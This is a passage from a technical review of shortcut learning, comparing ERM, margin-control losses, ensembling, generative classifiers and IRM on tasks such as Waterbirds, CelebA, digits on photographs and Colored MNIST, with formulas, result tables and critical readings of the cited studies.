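Each example's noise is almost perpendicular to every other example's, so weights along the minority examples' noise raise those examples' margins a lot and change the others only by small random amounts. Raising the margins of $k$ minority examples by $m$ takes weights with a squared norm of about $m^2k/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 minority examples, 1,000 inputs and $m=2$, this squared norm is 0.08. The shortcut and the memorised noise together would need a squared norm of about 0.09, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

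Puli and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. It assumes that there are enough training examples ($n$), that fewer than a tenth of them are in the minority, and that

$$d\ge C_1\,k\log(3n),\qquad B> C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The shortcut then contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$. A new minority example has different noise, which the model has not memorised, so accuracy on the minority falls below 50%. The result does not require more weights than training examples. The experiment had fewer than a third as many, and few people would think to question logistic regression in that setting.

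*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar task with and without noise inputs. Without them, the model first learned the shortcut, then moved its decision boundary to the stable feature and generalised well. With them, it memorised the minority examples, which left no further training signal for learning the stable feature. The paper's theorem proves both outcomes in the limit of a vanishing penalty and unlimited data. It requires only that the number of noise inputs be much larger than $\log n$, whereas Puli and colleagues require the number of inputs to grow with the number of minority examples. Their stricter condition is more plausible, because a linear model with far fewer noise inputs than minority examples cannot fit all of those examples using noise alone.

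Deep networks show signs of the same thing. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but barely affect it on majority examples. The network has high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on the minority.

### Controlling the margin

In Puli and colleagues' task, a classifier that uses only the stable feature has the same margin on every example, whereas one that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority than on the minority. Unequal margins are compatible with minimising the logistic loss as long as they all keep growing. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than input dimensions, the only linear classifier with equal margins on every example is the one that uses the stable feature alone.

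They therefore propose losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, under the name margin control:

- **σ-damp** multiplies the model's output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The loss is lowest at one particular margin.
- **σ-stitch** is the ordinary logistic loss up to a chosen margin and rises again beyond it.
- **Marg-log** adds a penalty on the logarithm of one plus the squared output.
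- **Spectral decoupling (SD)**, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for other reasons, adds a penalty on the squared output itself.

None of these requires the shortcut's value for any training example. Puli and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is for settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without group labels.

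| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| SD | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Margin control beat ERM in every comparison, usually by 5 to 10 points when group labels were available for validation, but these are averages over only two runs, and ERM's standard deviation on CelebA was 9.4 points in that setting. Tuning mattered at least as much as the loss. ERM gained 15 points on CelebA from a different way of choosing its hyperparameters, which is more than the better-tuned ERM gained from any margin-control loss. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing, so well-tuned ERM may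 already contain some margin control.

Recent theory qualifies their explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, most of them organised by the shortcut. They prove that as the SD penalty becomes very strong, the classifier approaches the one that squared loss would give, and that this classifier can still favour the shortcut. In their simplest case, with cluster centres at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on the direction of a cluster has magnitude

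$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ the variance within clusters, taken here as equal for all of them. At a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. At a variance of 0.001, both weights are close to 1. So the imbalance depends on variation within the clusters and can persist when margins are under control.

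This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' theorem, in which equal margins are achievable because the stable feature never varies among examples with the same label. Equal margins are not achievable in Lim and colleagues' data, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Photographs are surely closer to Lim and colleagues' data, which may be one reason why margin control improved worst-group accuracy without bringing it near 100%.

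### Why the two-feature model still makes no errors

Li's noiseless theorem, in which ERM gives the shortcut some weight but never misclassifies anything, describes the same kind of task with different assumptions.

| Analysis | Size of the shortcut | Other inputs | Training data | Result for ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Same as the stable feature | One stable number | Unlimited | Some shortcut weight, no errors |
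| Nagarajan and colleagues, geometric skew | Large enough to save on weights | Stable feature with many dimensions | Finite, few distinct minority examples | Lasting reliance, errors possible |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, statistical skew | Any fixed size | Stable inputs distributed alike in both groups | Finite, training stopped after some time | Reliance fades very slowly |
| Puli and colleagues | Much larger than the stable feature | One stable number and many noise inputs | Finite, small minority | Worse than chance on the minority |

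Li's model has no spare dimensions, so the classifier cannot memorise exceptions. It can fit an example with a misleading shortcut only by giving the stable feature more weight. Puli and colleagues point out that ERM learned only the stable feature in earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues for the same reason, since that data had no noise inputs either.

In the four-point task, a shortcut of any size is harmless if there is no penalty and training runs long enough. With a penalty, the shortcut's size matters even without noise. In the previous section's example, the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the penalty strength is 0.1. If the shortcut is made ten times as large, the same equations give contributions to the score of 1.17 from the stable feature and 1.48 from the shortcut, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 changes the contributions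 to 2.93 and 1.17, and the errors disappear. Weight decay can therefore hurt in this setting, although Nagarajan and colleagues recommend it as a cure for statistical skew.

Sample size also has a different effect here than with a noisy stable feature, where more data only strengthened the case for the shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' task, more data means more exceptions to memorise. If the number of noise inputs stays fixed, their theorem's condition eventually fails, and memorising noise is no longer an easy substitute for using the stable feature.

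### What a perfect stable feature tells a benchmark designer

Even when the label is fully predictable without the shortcut, ERM may or may not learn a robust classifier. With a perfect stable feature and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, ERM makes no errors in the four-point task but does worse than chance on the minority in Puli and colleagues' task. Designers sometimes cite this predictability to defend a benchmark, but it shows only that a robust classifier exists, at least in principle.

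The number of distinct minority examples is more informative than their percentage, because a large network could easily memorise a small number of them, such as the few waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. A benchmark designer could add new minority pictures while keeping the proportions fixed, or make the shortcut fainter, and see whether ERM still fails. Any reported result should also state how long ERM trained and with what penalty, because Puli and colleagues saw its worst-group accuracy on CelebA vary by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay.

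The margin-control results also make a win over ERM harder to interpret. Those losses use no environment labels and are not designed to find relations that hold across environments, yet they raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5 to 10 points. An invariant-learning method with a similar gain may have found the stable feature by comparing environments, or it may only have limited the margins. To distinguish these explanations, a benchmark would need to include a well-tuned margin-control loss as a baseline or rerun the invariant method with shuffled environment labels.

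## Digits on photographs, where networks stop using a perfect shortcut

In the previous section's tasks, the shortcut was sometimes wrong during training, so learning the stable feature could reduce ERM's training loss. If the shortcut is right on every training example, either feature can fit the data, and which one a network uses depends largely on how easy each is to extract.

### Separating predictivity from ease of extraction

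In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and its availability (how easy it is to extract) independently. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the stable feature and $z_s$ for the shortcut. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. Its sign therefore matches the label with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.

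The network never sees these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature is in the input. Multiplying $\alpha_s$ by ten makes the shortcut more prominent, but it predicts the label exactly as well as before. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues passed the stable feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network, so that a model had to undo more steps to recover it.

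Some use of the shortcut is reasonable here, because it carries information that the stable feature lacks. With predictivities of 85% and 90% and the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues set between the features within each class, the best classifier gives $z_s$ about 40% as much weight as $z_c$. They therefore compare a trained model with this optimal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis (LDA). They collect each classifier's predictions $\hat y_i$, coded 0 or 1, on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and compute

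$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

A classifier's reliance is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the stable feature. The model's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

When both features were right 90% of the time, deep networks preferred the larger one. They preferred a large enough shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

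The result for linear models follows partly from the measure, because a linear network trained to convergence has to score close to zero on it. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared loss, and when two labels are equally common, the linear model with the lowest squared loss has the same decision boundary as LDA. Puli and colleagues' linear model, which failed badly with a large shortcut, was trained with cross-entropy (logistic loss for two classes) and had hundreds of noise inputs it could use to memorise exceptions.

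In Hermann and colleagues' analysis of a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the network's predictions are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and $\mu$. To influence predictions more than a stable feature that is right 90% of the time, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs a scale only about 24% larger, and one that is right 70% of the time needs a scale about 2.4 times as large. The proof approximates the network's behaviour with a quadratic and assumes that examples within a class vary little. It shows which feature the network favours, but not by how much.

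Size also mattered in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on images of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature. The network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, the same architecture relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the label. Enlarging the birds, masking parts of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched landscape.

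Outside such experiments, ease of extraction is hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts both of Hermann and colleagues' terms, gives a formula for predictivity but calls availability much harder to define uniquely. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses availability to explain why simple artificial marks on chest X-rays influenced a network even when they appeared in only 5% of the positive images. But those marks never appeared in negative images, so they were always right when present, and the result may not carry over to a common cue that is often wrong.

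### Ten digits and their backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues kept the shortcut no more predictive than the stable feature. Hidayat (2026) studied a shortcut that always predicts the correct label in training, and varied how hard it is to learn, in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology titled *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

Hidayat cut the shapes of MNIST's handwritten digits out of CIFAR-10 photographs, which left a black digit on a natural background. Each of the ten digits has its own $N$ photographs, shared with no other digit. With $N=1$, every 3 in the training set appears on the same photograph. With $N=64$, the 3s are spread over 64 photographs, and the ten digits use 640 in all. In either case, memorising which photographs go with which digit is enough to label every training example without looking at the digit.

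The photographs for one digit have nothing in common except that Hidayat assigned them to it. A network that relies on them has to memorise which photographs go with each digit, and this list grows with $N$. Raising $N$ therefore makes the shortcut harder to extract, while the digits stay the same and the shortcut's predictivity remains 100%.

On a test set with the same pairing of digits and photographs, the main network's accuracy stayed high throughout. To find out which feature the network used, Hidayat built a second test set that reassigned the same photographs to different digits, so that 3s, for example, might appear on the photographs previously paired with 7s. The network had already been trained on all of these backgrounds, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from unfamiliar ones.

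On this shuffled test, every image has a true digit $y$ and a background digit $y_{bg}$, the one whose photographs supplied the background. The background-follow rate is the share of images for which the network answers with the background digit:

$$\text{BFR}=P(\hat y=y_{bg})$$

Accuracy alone would not distinguish a network that classifies a 3 on a 7's background as a 7 from one that classifies it as an 8. The follow rate counts only the first kind of error. Like accuracy, it cannot detect shortcut attraction.

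### From near-total reliance to almost none

The main network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Hidayat trained it with squared loss on five versions of the dataset, using four random starts for each. Hidayat also averaged the predicted probabilities of eight separately trained networks. The table gives accuracy on the shuffled test.

| Photographs per digit (N) | One network | Eight networks averaged |
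|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | Above 91% | Small further gain |

At the smallest values of $N$, the follow rate was close to 100%, so the network classified images almost entirely by background. At $N=8$, the rate had fallen to 26.9%. A LeNet given only the digits reached about 94% accuracy, and from $N=32$ the network given digits on photographs was nearly as accurate. ERM had stopped following the shortcut, even though it never failed in training and the objective had no term that discouraged its use.

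It is less clear why LeNet stopped using the backgrounds. It may have been unable to memorise 320 photographs in 30 passes through the data, or it may have learned the digits sooner and had little error left to correct. A control trained on backgrounds alone would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hidayat trained one only on digits. If LeNet could have learned the backgrounds, it might start using them under a different training schedule.

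The follow rate also needs a small correction, because it overstates how much the networks still rely on the background at $N=8$. The averaged networks were right on 88.4% of the images and followed the background on 16.3%, which adds up to 104.7%. An answer can count as both only if the digit is still on one of its own photographs, so this must be true of at least 4.7% of the shuffled images. If Hidayat reassigned the ten sets of photographs at random, one set would stay with its original digit on average, and even a network that read every digit correctly would have a follow rate of about 10%.

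### Where averaging helps

Comparing ERM with ensembling, which averages separately trained networks, shows how the strength of a shortcut determines whether a benchmark can tell a method from ERM. Ensembling is not an invariant-learning method, since it uses no environments and does nothing to discourage the shortcut. It gained 17.1 points at $N=8$ (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), mostly from adding one more network, and 4.6 points at $N=4$. A benchmark with only one photograph per digit, or with 64, would not have separated the two methods, because both fail at one and both succeed at 64.

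At small $N$, averaging did not help, although there was plenty of room for improvement. If all eight networks have learned to predict 7 from a certain photograph, they make the same mistake, and so does their average. At $N=8$, the networks presumably differed more in which backgrounds they relied on, so some of their errors cancelled.

Ensembling reduced the follow rate at $N=8$ from 26.9% to 16.3%. Hidayat cautions that this does not show whether the individual networks relied less on the background. They probably did not, because each member trained independently and in the same way as the single network. The improvement would then come from the averaging, and an ensemble could win on this benchmark even though none of its members had become better at ignoring photographs.

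An invariant-learning method could not have helped much with these training data, because each photograph always appears with the same digit. Testing such a method would require adding environments in which some digits appear on photographs paired with other digits.

The results also depended on the test set. In a further test, Hidayat used photographs that the network had never seen, and the largest gain came at $N=4$, where averaging raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6%. A new photograph does not point to any particular wrong digit, so it may be easier to overcome than a familiar one that does. But new photographs also differ from the training data in other ways, so this is a less clean test of the shortcut.

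### The same photographs with other networks

Hidayat repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, and with two larger convolutional networks called Wide ResNets. At $N=8$, single networks had the following accuracies on the shuffled test:

| Network | Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | Squared | 71.3% |
| LeNet | 62,000 | Cross-entropy | About 38% |
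| WRN-16-1 | 175,000 | Squared | 13.0% |
| WRN-28-1 | 369,000 | Squared | 26.6% |

The training images are built the same way in every row, so the shortcut is equally present and predictive. Yet one network mostly relies on the digit, while another gets almost everything wrong.

Switching LeNet from squared loss to cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 33.1 points. It also removed the benefit of ensembling at $N=8$, where the average of eight networks reached about 37%, 51.1 points lower than with squared loss. A researcher comparing ensembling with ERM on this dataset would have reported a 17-point gain with squared loss and no gain with cross-entropy. At $N=64$, cross-entropy was 2.7 points better than squared loss.

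The margins discussed in the previous section may explain part of the gap, since cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow and squared loss does not. The learning rate could also matter. The thesis lists only one, 1.0, which is rather high and may suit one loss better than the other.

Hidayat's explanation is that the larger networks can store a longer list of photographs, so they keep using the shortcut at values of $N$ where LeNet has stopped. WRN-16-1 fits this explanation, since it needed $N=64$ to pass 90%, while LeNet needed $N=32$. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because WRN-28-1 has twice as many parameters as WRN-16-1 and relied on the background less, passing 90% at $N=32$.

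In simpler tasks, larger networks can be more or less robust than smaller ones. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on points in a plane. When the classes were well separated by a straight line, ERM remained robust until about 99% of the training data carried the spurious correlation. When the stable boundary was error-free but complicated, larger networks were more robust than smaller ones. When the classes overlapped, so that every boundary made some errors, larger networks were more likely to use the shortcut, especially if few training examples contradicted it.

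These results fit with Hidayat's if extra capacity helps a network learn whichever feature would otherwise be too hard for it. That feature is the stable one when the boundary is complicated, and the list of backgrounds when the digits are on photographs. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the order of the two Wide ResNets.

*SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, finds that background noise mainly affects the length of a network's feature vector, while the foreground sound mainly affects its direction. Networks whose last layer compares only directions therefore lost less accuracy when the background changed than networks whose last layer also uses length.

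Several Wide ResNet runs did badly even on the unshuffled test, and Hidayat excluded results below 90% accuracy on that test. At $N=8$ this removed none of the 20 results for WRN-16-1 and one of the 10 for WRN-28-1, so it hardly affects the figures in the table. From $N=16$ upwards it removed between 6 and 10 of the 20 results for WRN-16-1, so the point at which that network stops following the background is much less certain than it is for LeNet.

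The thesis also lists these limitations: its images are artificial, real shortcuts are rarely perfect, and it includes no tests on standard datasets such as Waterbirds. One student did the work with a laptop graphics card. The design is still unusually informative, because a single number controls how hard the shortcut is to learn and the follow rate measures how often the network's answers match the shortcut.

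### Comparison with the eigenfunction account

Lim and colleagues' theory offers a way to measure ease of extraction on real data. It starts from a table $K$ that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The eigenvectors of this table are patterns of labels across the training set. In a very wide network with squared loss, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

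For any labelling $g$ of the training images, such as "red or blue", Lim and colleagues compute

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the table. The score is high when the labelling lines up with patterns that the network learns quickly.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of Hidayat's result. In the previous section's formula for the simplest linear case, a cluster's weight, $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$, falls as its share of the data shrinks. If each photograph forms a cluster, its share is $1/(10N)$. With a variance of 0.01, chosen only for illustration, its weight falls from 0.91 at $N=1$ to 0.56 at $N=8$ and 0.14 at $N=64$. Each digit's share stays at one tenth, so its weight does not fall. This gradual decline in the photographs' weight could still cause a steep rise in accuracy, because an answer flips as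 soon as the digit outweighs the background. Real photographs overlap far more than the clusters in the formula, and Hidayat did not measure $K$, so this is a rough consistency check.

Lim and colleagues' experiments show that a feature can be easy to extract without determining a network's answers. In their version of Colored MNIST, where 5% of training images have the misleading colour, the colour labelling scored clearly higher for ease of extraction than the digit labelling. The network nevertheless classified about 92% of the digits correctly when colour no longer predicted the label. That is below the 98% or more that the same kind of network reaches on ordinary MNIST, but far above what it would get by following colour. Ease of extraction was a better predictor of what the network learned first than of what it used in the end.

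The choice of loss function made almost no difference to accuracy in these experiments. Lim and colleagues got about 92% on Colored MNIST and about 82% on Waterbirds whether they used cross-entropy, squared loss or a penalty on large outputs. Hidayat's 33-point gap is therefore probably specific to a shortcut without exceptions, to intermediate values of $N$, or to his training recipe.

Pretraining can also reverse which feature is easier for a network to learn. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. With random initial weights, the network relied on colour. When it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many cats and dogs, it relied mainly on the animal, and labelling by animal now had the higher score. A benchmark that separates methods when networks are trained from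 scratch could therefore stop separating them when the networks are pretrained.

The score failed when there was more than one shortcut. Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from random weights. The network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the bird, even though the background scored lower than the true label throughout, which would suggest that it was not the easier feature to learn. Class imbalance had inflated the true label's score. About 78% of the training images show landbirds, so the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time, and that answer agrees with the true label more often than with the background label.

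Adding a shortcut does not always make generalisation worse. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, and tested them on images with mixed backgrounds. The networks relied heavily on a background shortcut and only weakly on an added watermark. With both present, accuracy was between the two single-shortcut results, apparently because the networks relied on the watermark partly in place of the background. Someone using a benchmark that records only one shortcut could mistake this for greater robustness.

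### Text classifiers that model the whole input

The networks discussed so far were discriminative classifiers, which learn only the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns how inputs of each class are distributed and picks the class under which the input is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that discriminative training is prone to shortcuts because, once a network has used a shortcut to fit most examples, little training signal remains for learning the stable feature.

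Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested whether the generative approach avoids this problem. They first compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size, on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy and got much worse as they added noise inputs, which it had to model but the discriminative network could ignore.

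The design of the generative network may account for some of this. Within each class, the shortcut's values form two clusters, one for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label and one for the rest. Kasa and colleagues' network describes each input with a single bell curve per class, which cannot represent two clusters. The true evidence from the shortcut never exceeds odds of nine to one, but the evidence this network calculates can grow without limit as the shortcut's value increases. A more flexible generative model might not have failed this way.

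Kasa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite film reviews, putting most positive ones in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. In the test, they assigned the styles at random. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model, and near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, which cannot come from the same test if its four groups are equally large, because a model with near-zero accuracy on one group could then reach at most about 75% overall.

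The last comparison used CivilComments, and the table shows worst-group accuracy for models of four sizes. The pseudo-generative version of GPT-2 also learns to predict the text, but it predicts the label as the next word after the whole comment.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
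| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The small model that scored 0.0% on the hardest demographic group had probably learned nothing beyond the class imbalance, like Lim and colleagues' network early in training. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score (an average that combines precision and recall for each class) was 0.833. A model that labelled every comment non-toxic, the more common label, would get the same figures. Kasa and colleagues describe the 0.0% as complete failure on that group, but it is not evidence that the model used demographic terms as a shortcut.

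The medium and large models give better evidence. The two versions of GPT-2 share an architecture but differ in whether the label comes before or after the text and in how they turn probabilities into an answer. These differences changed worst-group accuracy by 26 points at medium size and 17 at large size. The medium-size change was larger than the gap between BERT and either version of GPT-2 at that size. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the figures could shift with another run.

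## How shortcut strength decides the winner on Colored MNIST and language inference

The methods compared with ERM so far, such as margin control and ensembling, do not use environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which does, and tested it on Colored MNIST, a dataset they designed so that ERM would fail. Other researchers have since varied how reliable the digit and the colour are, so the two-feature model's predictions can be checked against trained networks.

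### From IRM to a penalty that a network can train on

IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

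Without the constraint, this would be ERM with equally weighted environments. The constraint requires that, given the features, the same classifier be best in every environment. In the two-country example, the landscape doesn't meet this constraint because each country needs a different classifier.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ depends on $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$. The example has two environments, which differ in how much $X_1$ and $Y$ vary. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both.

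Solving the problem exactly is hard, because each change to $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in every environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplify it in four steps:

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in each environment.
2. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier, but it misbehaves. If $\Phi$ shrinks $X_2$ almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight, so the penalty jumps just where $\Phi$ becomes invariant. They use the slope of the loss instead, which is zero at the best classifier and changes smoothly.
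3. A model could evade this penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging $w$ to match, which leaves the predictions unchanged. They prevent this by fixing $w$.
4. For linear models, they prove that a single number, $w=1$, is enough.

The result is IRMv1, the version that most experiments use:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

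Here $\Phi$ produces the final score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on whether multiplying all the scores in an environment by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss there.

A model that judges by the landscape with 85% confidence is underconfident in the country where the landscape is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time. With logistic loss, the slopes in the two countries are about −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015.

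Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a predictor invariant across the training environments is invariant in all environments if the training environments are varied enough and their number grows with the input dimension. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### Colored MNIST as a two-feature problem

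To build Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with 25% probability. They coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They trained small fully connected networks and averaged their results over ten runs.

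| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The two-feature model accounts for most of ERM's result. The digit matches the label 75% of the time, so $\gamma=0.5$. Colour matches it 85% of the time on average in training, so $\bar\rho=0.7$. Since $\bar\rho$ is above $\gamma$, the model predicts that ERM will classify by colour and be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test. ERM's training accuracy was slightly higher than any rule based on digit and colour should reach, so the network had probably memorised some of the images.

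IRM's accuracy came within about 6 points of the greyscale model's. IRM still lost 4 points between training and test, so it had not discarded colour completely.

The same calculation gives the penalty weight $\lambda$ that IRM needs to select the digit model over the colour model. Summed over the two training environments, the logistic loss is about 0.85 for a model that follows colour with 85% confidence and about 1.12 for one that follows the digit with 75% confidence. The colour model's penalty is $0.015\lambda$ and the digit model's is zero, so the digit model has the lower total only when $\lambda$ is above about 19. With a smaller $\lambda$, IRM would select the colour model too.

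### What happens with less label noise

When a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, $\gamma$ is $1-2\eta$. If colour still agrees with the label after flipping 85% of the time, digit and colour are equally reliable at $\eta=0.15$. ERM should then follow the digit when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped and colour when more are.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, trained small convolutional networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. The last two columns give test accuracy.

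| Labels flipped | Rule predicted for ERM | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Digit | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| 10% | Digit | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| 25% | Colour | 39.5% | 73.2% |

Without noise, the methods tie because ERM has no fault to correct. With 25% noise, IRM wins by 34 points, although its standard error is 9 points. ERM did better here than in the original experiment, perhaps because Qiao and Low used a small validation set from the test environment to choose each method's settings.

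The prediction is less successful at 10% noise. IRM's scores suggest that the test labels carry the same noise as the training labels. If so, a network that always followed the digit would score about 90%, and one that always followed colour would score about 10%. ERM mostly followed the digit but scored well below 90%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because MNIST has tens of thousands of pictures, enough to make a difference between 85% and 90% obvious.

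Qiao and Low's explanation is memorisation. In their theory, the shortcut agrees with the clean label, and the noise comes afterwards. This order matters. If colour agrees with the clean label 85% of the time and a quarter of the labels are then flipped, colour agrees with the final label only 67.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit. The digit remains the better feature at any noise level below 50%, so with unlimited data ERM should never switch to colour. (Their description of the experiment fits either order.)

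With limited data, though, a large enough model can also memorise the examples that its rule gets wrong, as in Puli and colleagues' task. Let $p$ be the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the clean label, $n$ the number of examples and $C$ the cost of memorising one of them, measured in squared weights. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, a linear classifier that uses the shortcut and memorises the rest has weights no larger than one that uses the stable feature and memorises the rest if

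$$\lVert w_{\text{stable}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ n(1-p)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra weight needed to read the stable feature, and the right side is the extra weight needed to memorise the additional examples that the shortcut gets wrong compared with the stable feature. When $p$ is 0.85, these additional examples are 15% of the data without label noise but only 7.5% with 25% noise, because a classifier that uses the stable feature must then memorise wrong labels too. Noise therefore reduces the stable feature's advantage, and more data restores it because the right side grows with $n$.

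The theorem applies to linear classifiers with many more input features than examples, but the networks behaved similarly. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 with 25% noise, ERM memorised the wrong labels. IRM largely did not, and neither did V-REx, a method that penalises differences in average loss between environments.

Qiao and Low trace IRM's resistance to its gradient. For a single example with a positive label and a score of $\phi$, the IRMv1 gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

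$$1-2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big)$$

where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the model's confidence in the positive label. They report that $\lambda$ usually has to be above 100 to work well on Colored MNIST. At 100, the factor becomes negative when confidence is barely above 50% and stays negative until about 78%, so training pushes the score back down. This treats every example as an environment of its own. The actual penalty averages the slope over a whole environment before squaring it, so errors on different examples can cancel, and the calculation can only suggest what happens in practice.

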